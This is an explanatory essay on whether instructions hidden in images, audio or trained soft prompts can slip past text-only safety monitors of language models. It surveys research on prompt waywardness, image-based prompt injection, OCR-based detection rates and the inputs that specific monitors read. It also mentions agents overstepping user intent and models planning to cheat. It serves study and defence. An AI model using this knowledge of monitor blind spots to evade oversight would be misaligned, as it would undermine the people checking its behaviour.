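# Can instructions in images, audio and learned embeddings evade text-based monitoring?

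## How continuous inputs reach a language model and what a text monitor reads

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many current models also accept pictures and sound, which enter the network as lists of numbers that need not match any word. Developers use monitors, which are people or programs that look for harmful requests and harmful behaviour. Many monitors read only text: what the user typed, what the model wrote and which commands it issued. Someone who wants to misuse a model might try to put an instruction into a picture, a recording or a set of trained numbers, so that the model acts on it while the text the monitor reads looks harmless.

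### From words and pictures to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that is often several thousand numbers long. From this point on, the network handles only vectors. Each layer of the network updates the vector at every position in the sequence, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Attention lets each position draw on the vectors at other positions, so the vector for a word late in a prompt can depend on something much earlier. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, picks a token, and repeats the process to produce the next one.

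A vision-language model adds two parts to this. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, a study of what image vectors encode, set out the usual design. An image encoder, which is a network trained beforehand on pictures, produces a sequence of vectors, typically one for each square patch of the image. A connector, often no more than a single linear layer or a very small network, converts each of these to the length of the language model's embeddings. The converted vectors are visual tokens, and the model receives them in one sequence with the embeddings of the typed text:

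x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ]

Each p is a visual token, and each e is the embedding of a typed token. The e's all come from the lookup table. The p's come from the connector, and the design doesn't require a p to equal any row of the table. The p's occupy token positions but aren't tokens from the vocabulary, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls them "pseudo-tokens".

PaliGemma-3B, the open vision-language model that Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Process then Retrieve*, turns a 448 by 448 pixel image into 1,024 visual tokens, one for each 14 by 14 pixel square. A one-line question about the image adds perhaps a dozen text tokens, so most of what the language model processes in such an exchange was never text.

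A language model can use these vectors even when only the connector is trained. Krojer and colleagues paired three language models with three image encoders and trained only the connector in each of the nine pairs. Another model scored the resulting captions for quality on a ten-point scale. The nine pairs averaged 6.0, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a finished commercial-grade system. Even the pairs built on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged 4.4. So a network trained on text can describe a scene from vectors that are not word embeddings. These results don't show whether it would also obey a command delivered through such vectors.

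Some models inject image information into the language model layer by layer instead of putting the image into the input sequence. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares these models with the design above. In the layer-by-layer models, image representations stay separate from text representations at every depth. In both designs, the image never passes through the vocabulary.

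Sound can reach a language model the way pictures do, through an encoder that turns short stretches of a recording into vectors. Other systems have no separate language model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network, trained end to end on text, vision and audio, that processes all inputs and outputs. Older voice assistants used speech recognition software to transcribe what the user said, and the rest of the system got only the words. When a model gets only a transcript, a monitor can read exactly what the model reads. But a model that gets the recording also receives tone, background noise and anything else in the signal that a transcript leaves out.

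A model's operator can also supply vectors directly, without an image or audio. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before or after the ordinary input to change what a model does without changing its weights. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wrote the combined input as [P; X], where P holds the new vectors and X holds the embeddings of the user's text. The vectors for a written prompt must come from the rows of the embedding matrix. Lester and colleagues removed that restriction and trained every number in P until the model gave the right answers.

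Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with versions of Google's T5 model. Retraining the whole network worked better for small models. At 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched it with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters, and even a prompt of a single vector did well. The prompts got the model to do a task, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, more or less as a written instruction would. But the researchers had the model's weights and could write directly into its input layer, and a person typing into a chatbot has neither kind of access.

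### Few words, much space

The vocabulary supplies a finite set of points in the space of possible input vectors. In a toy example with two-number vectors, the whole vocabulary might be *open* at (1, 0), *close* at (0, 1) and *send* at (−1, 0). Typed text can produce only these three vectors, but a visual token might land at (0.6, 0.5). That point is 0.64 from *open* and 0.78 from *close*, so its nearest word is *open*, but only by a small margin. Another visual token at (3, −2) is far from all three words, and its nearest word is also *open*.

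Nearest-token decoding replaces each input vector with the closest vocabulary token. It recovers typed text exactly, because each vector matches its own token's vector exactly. For any other input, it still returns a token, however poor the match, and it returns the same token for infinitely many different vectors. Researchers have trained soft prompts that make a model do one task while their nearest tokens spell out something unrelated or contrary, a finding known as prompt waywardness.

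Real embeddings allow far more possible inputs. A five-vector soft prompt for the largest T5 model contains 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one position in a typed prompt has 32,000 possible values. If each number in a free vector could take only two values, one position would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, a 1,234-digit number, though most of these inputs may do nothing interesting. Someone who uploads a picture also has less freedom than someone who trains a soft prompt, because the uploader chooses pixels and can only reach vectors that the encoder and connector produce from some picture.

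The vectors of ordinary pictures mostly fall outside the region that text embeddings occupy. Shanbhag and colleagues cite earlier work in which visual tokens start out nearly at right angles to that region. Visual tokens are also more similar to one another than word embeddings are. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) measured the similarity within each group on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Word embeddings averaged 0.04, so they are spread well apart, while visual tokens averaged 0.38, with many near-duplicates.

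Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40 per cent of the visual tokens they examined carried nothing specific to the picture. These tokens were almost the same for every image, and removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Their nearest vocabulary entries were mostly fragments such as "igh" and "jav", or stray punctuation. The other 60 per cent lay closer to the text embeddings, and the name of an object in the picture was often among the five nearest tokens. Nearest-token decoding therefore recovers some real content from an ordinary photograph, along with many meaningless fragments. A monitor that treated those fragments as signs of tampering would flag nearly every harmless photograph.

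Evidence is mixed on whether the model turns a picture into something like words at some layer, where a monitor could pick them up. Shanbhag and colleagues copied the hidden states at image positions from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma into layers 15–17, near the end of its 18 layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the normal ones using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The average was 0.20 for the swap at image positions and 34.23 for the same swap at text positions. They conclude that image representations pass through the network almost unchanged. The result could equally mean that by layer 15 the text positions already contain the information they need from the picture, so overwriting the image positions would have little effect whatever they held. In contrast, *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual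 Context inside the VLM* found that visual tokens placed in the sequence drifted towards the language region as they moved up the layers.

### What a text-based monitor reads

A text-based monitor is a person, classifier or model that judges safety from text alone. The operator chooses which text it gets, and that choice varies a good deal between products.

The simplest text monitor classifies the user's typed message, the model's answer, or both. For voice conversations with GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of the incoming and outgoing audio, and blocked the output if either transcript contained harmful language. For images, a second model can write a description for the monitor to read. For OpenAI's newer voice models, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation, but does not specify whether they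 use a transcript or the audio itself.

Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a second language model could flag misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, often because the first model had explicitly stated its plan to cheat. The company now lists such monitoring among its layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing. Because the model writes the reasoning itself, an instruction in a picture might leave a trace there even if the monitor never receives the picture, though it might not.

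Coding agents also write tool calls, which are text commands to run a program, fetch a web page or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for these commands in Claude Code, its coding agent. The guard runs in auto mode, which is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow each risky call. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input because it might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile content usually comes in through them. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

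This monitor is designed never to receive the material most likely to carry an attack. In its designers' example, a file tells the agent to post a set of secret keys to a web address. The monitor doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command that posts the keys, and it can block that command because the user never asked for it. In Anthropic's tests, the full system let through 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls. Fifty-two is a small sample, and Anthropic did not build these tests around images or audio, but they give some idea of how much a monitor can catch from actions alone.

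None of these monitors receives the pixels, the recording, the visual tokens, a soft prompt or the hidden states. Some guards do receive some of these, but they fall outside the definition. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) define a multimodal guard as a model that takes an image and a text prompt and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, plus a risk category. Their examples are Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA Guard and OpenAI's omni-moderation service. OpenAI's internal monitoring also uses more than text. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stack with activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal values, at the bottom, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders.

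### The argument in four premises

The worry about text-based monitoring rests on four claims.

1. A continuous input, one that reaches the model as vectors which need not equal any token's embedding, can change behaviour as an instruction does.
2. Someone with a motive can get such an input into the model.
3. No text available to the monitor conveys what the input does.
4. The resulting output gives no sign either.

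A text-based monitor will miss an input if all four claims are true of that same input. The soft prompts of Lester and colleagues make the first claim easy to believe, but the researchers controlled the model. A photograph of a handwritten order is easy to upload, but anybody can read it. An experiment that confirms one claim for one kind of input leaves the other three open for that input, and may have confirmed it under conditions that make another claim false.

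The first claim also requires more than disrupting the model. Noise that makes a model's output incoherent has changed its behaviour, but an instruction directs the model towards a particular result, even when the user's question changes.

Depending on the system, the input might come from the user, a stranger who puts a picture on a web page that an agent will open, someone who publishes a soft prompt for others to download, or another model that passes on its internal vectors. These sources differ greatly in their access to the model that processes the input. The stranger, for example, usually cannot look inside that model and may not know which model it is.

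Whether the output reveals an attack depends mostly on what the attacker wants. Sending a password file to an outside server requires a tool call, and a classifier like Anthropic's reads that call before it runs. Biasing a product recommendation or leaving an inconvenient fact out of a summary requires only fluent, ordinary sentences, so to detect it a monitor would need to compare the output with what the answer should have been.

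### Three cases that look alike

Discussions of hidden instructions in images often run together three situations with different remedies.

In one case, the monitor never receives the instruction. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an organisation whose filter checks typed messages for dangerous requests. An attacker uploads an image containing a written request for the synthesis of a dangerous compound, and types a friendly message asking for help with the assignment in the photo. The filter receives only the typed message, while the model receives both and complies. Bhattarai and Vu offer this as an illustration, not an experiment, but the mechanism is hardly in doubt. Anyone who looked at the image could read the request, and the filter missed it only because it had no access to the image, so the fix is to provide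 that access.

Suppose the organisation now adds software that extracts writing from images and passes it to the filter. The monitor can then read the instruction in the same upload, just as it can read spoken commands once they are transcribed. How well this works depends on whether the transcription captures everything the model picks up, including small print and words spoken under music. The monitor may still miss such instructions, but better transcription would help, and an operator can measure how much.

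The remaining case is an input with no faithful text form. The clearest candidates are soft prompts, along with images and sounds that someone has altered slightly, using numerical search, to make the model behave in a chosen way. A caption for an altered photograph of a dog would correctly say that it shows a dog but convey nothing about the alteration's effect on the model. A better caption would not obviously help, because the effect need not depend on anything a viewer would call the content of the picture.

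The phrase "no faithful text form" is imprecise, however. Anyone who has watched the altered photograph make a model reply in French can accurately describe that effect in words. It is harder to get that description from the vectors beforehand. Several methods attempt something like this, including the logit lens, which applies the model's output vocabulary matrix to a hidden state to find out which tokens it favours. Whether text can convey what an input does therefore depends on the methods available to the monitor, and a better method could succeed on an input that defeats every monitor today.

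## Learned vectors whose nearest words mislead

Nearest-token decoding is the simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text. It needs only the prompt's vectors and the model's embedding matrix, and takes a fraction of a second. If the decoded words described what the prompt does, a text-based monitor could check soft prompts as easily as typed ones.

### An encouraging early result

Lester and colleagues decoded the soft prompts they had trained for T5 by listing the five tokens closest to each vector by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The five tokens were usually related. One vector's neighbours were all forms of "technology", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The neighbours of random vectors from the same space were not related in this way, which Lester and colleagues took as a sign that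 training was producing something like words.

Some of these words also fitted the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their neighbours, and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. When the researchers started a vector from one of the permitted answers, that answer was often still nearby after training. The permitted answers also appeared near vectors started from random numbers, so training had moved those vectors towards relevant words.

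However, the nearest words did not form an instruction when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often shared the same nearest token, and Lester and colleagues found "little interpretability" in the sequences as a whole. A run of science words might suggest a prompt's subject, but not what the model will do with a question on that subject. A tight cluster of neighbours shows only where a vector lies. Finding out whether the words account for the prompt's effect would require a test that separates the words from the effect.

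### The waywardness hypothesis

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tried to do that. They defined one operation for going from text to vectors and another for going back. The first takes a text p_d of L tokens and looks up each token's embedding:

c-proj(p_d) = p_d E

E is the embedding matrix. The text p_d is written as a table with L rows, each holding a single 1 in the column of the chosen token, so the multiplication picks the matching rows out of E. The reverse operation, d-proj, takes L vectors and returns L tokens. At each position it picks the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. (To get a dot product, multiply two vectors number by number and add up the results.)

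The hypothesis concerns any prompt length L, any model M and any task with dataset D. It holds that there is a small number Δ such that, for every text p_d of L tokens, some soft prompt p̃ meets two conditions:

1. |ℓ(p̃; D_test) − ℓ(p*; D_test)| < Δ
2. d-proj(p̃) = p_d

Here ℓ is the model's average loss on the test data, and p* is the best soft prompt of the same length. So p̃ works almost as well as the best prompt and decodes exactly to the chosen text. That text can be anything, including a description of a contrary task. For example, a prompt that makes a model label film reviews as positive or negative might decode to an instruction to flip a review's sentiment.

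The hypothesis does not say how small Δ must be, so the size of the gap found in experiments matters. Khashabi and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification tasks. Two involve grading film reviews, on either two levels (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The others involve sorting news stories by topic (AGNews), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and identifying the type of answer a question calls for (TREC).

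Their target texts were 32 instructions written for other tasks and 30 random passages from the Pile, a large text corpus. One passage was a line of computer code. They trained a soft prompt for every pairing of task and text with three random seeds, 930 prompts in all, and rewarded each for accuracy and for staying close to its target text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same lengths for accuracy alone. They scored each decoded text by its word overlap with the target, using an F1 score that ignores punctuation and articles and reaches 100 per cent when the words match.

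| Task | Classes | Accuracy, unrestricted prompt (%) | Accuracy, prompt tied to unrelated text (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | 4 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 2 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 6 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

On four of the five tasks, the prompts decoded to almost exactly the chosen text and lost no more than 2 per cent of their accuracy. TREC was the exception, with an overlap of 86 per cent. (The SST-5 scores look poor, but a guesser choosing among five classes of similar size would be right about 20 per cent of the time.)

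Strictly, these averages fall short of the second condition, which requires a perfect match. An overlap of 94 per cent usually means one wrong word, and in the published examples that word is sometimes a clue to the task. In one SST-5 prompt "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and in another "terrible" appeared in the middle of the line of code. One would expect a word like "terrible" in a prompt for grading film reviews, so an alert reader might have guessed the task. But other prompts in the same set matched their texts perfectly and were about as accurate, so a monitor couldn't count on such clues.

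Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained prompts to have those descriptions as their nearest words. This reduced accuracy by 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.4 per cent for the 62 irrelevant texts. If the nearest words contributed much to performance, the accurate descriptions should have reduced accuracy less than the irrelevant texts did.

Some irrelevant texts were harder to override than others. Instructions for other tasks lowered performance by about 2.2 per cent on average across the five tasks, and random passages by about 0.6 per cent. A plausible reason is that a vector close to a word keeps some of that word's influence, so training has more to overcome when the words form a rival instruction. If so, it is fairer to compare accurate instructions with irrelevant ones, which lowered performance by 1.6 and 2.2 per cent respectively.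 This slightly favours the accurate instructions, but with only five accurate texts per task, the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

The length of the text mattered more. Accurate prompts overlapped with the text by less than 60 per cent when it had only four tokens, but almost perfectly when it had 14 or more. Four vectors may be too few to make a small model do the task while also staying close to fixed words. Lester and colleagues got good results from a single vector in their largest T5 model, so larger models might need fewer.

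The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, keeping the prompt close to an unrelated text reduced accuracy by 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and by 0.2 per cent in the largest, with 1.5 billion. This trend is worrying for anyone who hopes to interpret soft prompts by their nearest words, but the evidence comes from four sizes of GPT-2, all tiny by present standards.

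### Why different inputs decode to the same words

A vector decodes to the token with the nearest embedding, so a whole region of the space decodes to each token. Suppose the closest other token to *summarise* lies at distance d. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than d/2 from *summarise* is more than d/2 from every other token, so it decodes to *summarise*. These vectors form a ball of radius d/2, which contains infinitely many of them. The full region is usually larger than this ball, and the regions of all the tokens together fill the space.

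Many inputs can therefore share a decoded text, and they can still have different effects because the network doesn't round each input to the nearest word. The first layer works on the exact numbers, and later layers can amplify whatever differences remain.

In a two-dimensional example of this, *summarise* is at (1, 0), *translate* is at (0, 1), and the two inputs are u = (1.1, 0.1) and v = (4, −5).

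| | Distance to *summarise* | Distance to *translate* | Decodes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.42 | *summarise* |
| v = (4, −5) | 5.83 | 7.21 | *summarise* |

Both inputs decode to *summarise*, but they are 5.87 apart, about four times the distance between the two words. Now suppose that one unit in the first layer computes

r(x, y) = max(0, −y − 1)

This gives 0 for *summarise*, *translate* and u, but 4 for v. Later layers could respond to that 4 by doing something unrelated to summarising, and no text written with these two words would produce a 4.

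A closer input can give the same output. If the unit computes max(0, −50y − 1) instead, the point (1, −0.1), which is only 0.1 from *summarise*, also gives 4, while both words and u still give 0. The prompts of Khashabi and colleagues were more like this point, since training kept them close to their target texts.

Khashabi and colleagues attribute the variety of effects within a region to depth, because a network with many layers can respond very differently to similar inputs. The smaller losses in larger models fit this explanation, but the larger versions of GPT-2 have longer embeddings as well as more layers, so either could be responsible for the trend.

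Khashabi and colleagues prove this argument for every true distance measure, but the decoder in their experiments uses the dot product, which is not a distance. A vector's distance to itself is zero, so no other vector can be closer. But a vector can have a higher dot product with another vector than with itself, and the dot product tends to favour long vectors. If *translate* were at (2, 1), for example, the typed word *summarise* would score 1 with itself and 2 with *translate*, so it would decode to the wrong word even though nobody had altered it. In a large vocabulary, some tokens might have no region of vectors that decode to them.

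In practice this changes little. The experiments used the dot product and still recovered most of the chosen words. Doubling or tripling a vector also doesn't change the word it decodes to under the dot product, because every score grows in proportion. Any word that some vector decodes to therefore still has infinitely many such vectors. But the gap does show that the decoded text depends on the measure as well as the input, so two monitors using different measures could get different words from the same soft prompt.

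### The same effect in image models

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates an image from a description; OWL-v2, which finds named objects in a photograph; and a version of CLIP that sorts photographs into named classes. Each has a text encoder, a network that turns the written prompt into vectors for the rest of the system. Trabucco and colleagues replaced a noun in the prompt with a single vector, trained on eight pictures to represent one visual concept.

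They started each vector from an ordinary word, which they called its anchor, and limited how far training could move it. They set each limit as a fraction of the distance from the anchor to the closest other word. At a limit of 0.5, the vector can move at most half that distance, so its nearest word has to be the anchor. They trained 4,800 vectors, covering 40 concepts, ten anchors per concept, four limits and three models.

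Letting the vector move beyond that limit did not improve performance further. With a vector whose nearest word was "cat", Stable Diffusion drew a vase. Trabucco and colleagues also compared vectors anchored to the name of the concept with vectors anchored to unrelated words, and found no real difference in performance. This evidence is in one way stronger than the GPT-2 result, because the researchers only had to keep these vectors near a word, without rewarding them for resembling a text.

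The study also suggests that the trained vector behaves much like its anchor word in the early layers of the text encoder and that the difference takes effect late. The researchers trained a vector for *sombrero* from the anchor *strawberry*, then generated images using only the early layers of the 24-layer encoder. The images showed strawberries. As they included more layers, the representation moved away from the anchor, and with the full encoder the images showed sombreros.

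The trained vectors also depended heavily on the model they were trained for. A linear map could move the vectors for ordinary words from one model's input space to another's with little loss, but the trained vectors usually performed badly after the same move. Trabucco and colleagues therefore compare them to adversarial attacks, small changes that exploit the peculiarities of one network. However, these vectors named things to draw or find rather than telling a chatbot or an agent what to do.

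### What ordinary soft prompts decode to

Both studies deliberately produced learned vectors whose nearest words did not match their effect. A developer who trains a soft prompt for an honest purpose has no reason to do this, so the prompt's nearest words might reveal more about what it does.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that for small language models the nearest tokens of ordinary soft prompts are gibberish, and that typing those tokens instead loses all of the improvement the prompt gave. They propose testing whether a decoded prompt is faithful, meaning it captures what the original prompt does, and scrutable, meaning a person can make sense of it. Ordinary soft prompts failed both tests, while the prompts of Khashabi and colleagues decoded to text that was scrutable but not faithful.

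A monitor could also read a prompt's exact words and have no idea what the prompt was for. Patel and colleagues used a program that searches for effective prompts made only of real tokens, so nothing is lost in decoding. For DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, it found that "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" made the model classify film reviews with 81 per cent accuracy. When they also rewarded the program for more probable wording, it still produced an obscure prompt, "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71 per cent.

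Several researchers have since decoded soft prompts for much newer models. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a soft prompt of four vectors for Gemma 3 4B, trained to copy the effect of the typed instruction "Be concise." The soft prompt closed 97 per cent of the gap between the model's outputs with and without that instruction. The tokens nearest to its vectors were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word meaning "became". All had a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so none was a good match.

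In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models of 7 to 35 billion parameters that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They tried to reproduce each improvement in the original model with a soft prompt of 256 vectors. The prompts recovered at least 90 per cent of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings, which covered mathematics, programming and agent tasks. One prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, from 24.9 to 45.7 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent for the reinforcement-trained model.

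Zhang and colleagues found that between 84 and 100 per cent of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word, although most had moved far from it. A monitor that decoded such a prompt would recover roughly the starting text, which would contain little sign of what training had added, no matter how large its effect on the model was.

Zhang and colleagues found that one of the mathematics prompts mainly got the model to check its intermediate results. The prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between the original model's outputs and those of the improved one, while written instructions to the same effect closed at most 2.1 per cent. A short English description was therefore a poor substitute for the prompt, but a monitor could still use it to identify the prompt's main effect.

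*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar result for a single trained token that started from the word "thing". In versions of Qwen and Gemma, the vector ended far from "thing", but "thing" was still its nearest word. This is weaker evidence of hidden effects, because the trained token had little effect on the original models by itself. On Gemma it had no measurable effect on the behaviour under study, so an uninformative word like "thing" described it reasonably well.

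*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests whether the nearest words can replace learned vectors. The researchers trained prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, find objects in specialised images such as aerial and thermal photographs. They started the vectors from the token for a blank space, and after training the nearest text tokens were still close to that starting point. They then replaced each vector with its nearest token and ran the model again. Across six of the eight datasets where the model could do the task at all, the replacements kept about a third of the total improvement. On the other two, they did worse than no prompt. These detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's main text that the replacements kept most of the adaptation.

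In another test, the researchers left the object's name out of the question, so the soft prompt had to supply it. The nearest words again stayed close to the blank space, but the nearest visual tokens from photographs were patches showing the object. A search restricted to words therefore missed this information. The researchers tried replacing vectors with their nearest patches only for the main prompts, which they had trained with the object names in the question and whose vectors did not match patches of the object. This worked worse overall than replacing the vectors with words, and on three datasets the model returned no usable answer.

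In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers trained four ten-vector prompts that made a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply lists of numbers without any written instruction. With these prompts, the model answered 86 to 100 per cent of test questions correctly. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, whether the prompt was for addition or multiplication. Their cosine similarity to it was about 0.8, far higher than for "London" in the conciseness prompt. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) found that an ordinary token's similarity to its closest neighbour was typically 0.55 to 0.63, while vectors made from speech scored only 0.11 to 0.14 with their closest tokens. A low score at least indicates that the match is poor, but the musical symbol shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that the nearest token means anything.

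### When decoding works

In recent models, nearest-token decoding sometimes reveals roughly what a learned vector does. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each of 15 simple behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or keeping to a certain number of words. In Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the nearest tokens named the correct language or number.

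Radevski and colleagues started each of these vectors from the average of the embeddings in the written instruction, so a vector for Spanish began close to the word for Spanish. They also trained a vector that goes between two of the others to make the model follow both. This vector started from zeros, and its nearest words were nearly random, even though it worked on combinations of behaviours that were not in its training data.

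Across these recent experiments, the decoded text often reflects where training started. A prompt started from an accurate description may still decode to words that describe it, and one started from a blank space may still decode to blanks. There are exceptions, such as the answer words that appeared in Lester and colleagues' randomly started prompts. The earlier waywardness result fits the pattern, since Khashabi and colleagues started every prompt from its target text. Their reward for closeness also had an effect, since overlap rose when they gave the reward more weight, but some of the match may have come from the starting point.

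This makes it hard for a monitor to distinguish accurate decoded text from misleading text. Whoever trains the prompt also chooses its initial vectors, so the decoded words may reflect that choice more than the prompt's effect.

### What a monitor can conclude

Nobody appears to have repeated the full waywardness test on a current language model, by choosing unrelated texts in advance and measuring how much accuracy a prompt loses when it is made to decode to them. The recent studies show that powerful prompts can decode to nonsense or to their starting words, but not how easily someone could make a prompt for a current model decode to a convincing false description. There is good reason to expect that this can be done, because current models also use the exact input vectors without rounding them to words, and the accuracy loss was smaller in larger GPT-2 models. It is unknown how much performance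 would be lost on an open-ended instruction to an agent rather than a choice among six labels.

The results are strong evidence against using nearest-token decoding as a safety check, but weaker evidence that no text could convey what such an input does. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), one of several attempts to improve on nearest-token decoding, accepts that nearest tokens are often misleading and trains a separate model to describe soft prompts in words.

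Like Lester and colleagues, all these researchers could place trained vectors directly in a model's input. A company that downloads a soft prompt from a stranger lets that stranger do much the same. Someone who uploads a picture has less control over the vectors, so the success of a trained vector doesn't prove that a picture could have the same effect.

The output also revealed what most of these prompts did. If a prompt decodes to a line of code but makes the model label film reviews, running it on a few reviews will easily show this. Such trial runs are a much better check on a downloaded soft prompt than nearest words, but they can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual cases. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a prompt for ranking job applicants that decodes to a harmless description but discriminates against a group missing from the customer's trial examples.

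## What transcription recovers from written words in pictures and from speech

A written note in a photograph or a spoken sentence in a recording can be transcribed faithfully, whereas a soft prompt may have no accurate equivalent in words. A monitor can catch a written or spoken command from a transcript if the transcript preserves the command and the monitor recognises it.

### Turning pictures and sound into text

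Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the characters in an image and outputs them as text. It works well on screenshots, scanned pages and photographed notes, and can recover a command word for word. A captioning model describes the whole picture, so its output might be "a man holding a handwritten sign" without the words on the sign. Speech recognition outputs the words spoken in a recording but little other information.

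Checking one file can require more than one of these tools. A PDF stores text separately from the page shown on screen, and the two can differ. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of commands hidden in PDFs, points out that checking the stored text may miss words that appear only on the rendered page, while OCR may miss content that is only in the file.

The transcriber and the model can also receive different versions of an image. If an application shrinks a page before passing it to the model but runs OCR on the original, small print may be legible to only one of them. It is safest to transcribe the copy that the model receives.

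Faint lettering raises a similar problem, though it also makes the attack less reliable. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, drew commands on ordinary photographs and gave them to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The model obeyed conspicuous lettering in 73 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the wording. Smaller or fainter lettering worked less often, and the best camouflaged version succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The model often misses words that people overlook, but this helps a monitor only if its OCR is at least as sensitive as the model. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest OCR screening but did not test it.

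*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs OCR twice, once on the screenshot and once on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, to pick up pale text on a pale background. Its detector, which also measures the texture of the image, caught 66 per cent of attacks with this step and 57 per cent without it.

### Detection rates for images

Prompt injection means planting commands in content that a model will process for someone else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested five text detectors on injections aimed at web-browsing agents. The best was PromptArmor, which asks a general language model whether a text contains a planted command. Du and colleagues ran the same five detectors on OCR transcripts of screenshots from a closely matched set of attacks. PromptArmor caught 29 per cent on average across eight attacks, and the other four caught 0 to 7 per cent.

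The 29 per cent figure understates what transcription can do, because three of the eight attacks alter an image without adding readable words, so no transcript could have contained their commands. On the other five, PromptArmor averaged 46 per cent. Comparing the two studies gives some idea of why that average was not higher.

| Where the command appears | Caught in the original text (%) | Caught in an OCR transcript of the screenshot (%) |
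|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent form field | 92 | 39 |
| Forum post or issue report | 61 | 38 |
| Fake pop-up window | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed set of pop-ups, emails and messages | 87 | 76–78 |

The large drop for the form field is consistent with OCR missing much of the faint text. However, a screenshot transcript also contains the rest of the page, so the detector may sometimes have received the command and failed to pick it out. Better OCR would have made almost no difference for the fake pop-ups, since PromptArmor missed them even when given the exact words. Liu, Wang and colleagues think the surrounding text obscured the command. GPT-4o caught 84 per cent of the pop-ups in Du and colleagues' test when given the screenshots themselves.

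Detection worked less well on captions. In one attack, altered product photographs steered the captioning model into writing commands in some of its captions. PromptArmor caught 40 per cent of the 94 captions with an explicit command. The detectors caught between 0 and 8 per cent of another 204 captions that were misleading but contained no explicit command. Detection of planted forum posts also fell by about half when the researchers rewrote the posts to be less direct.

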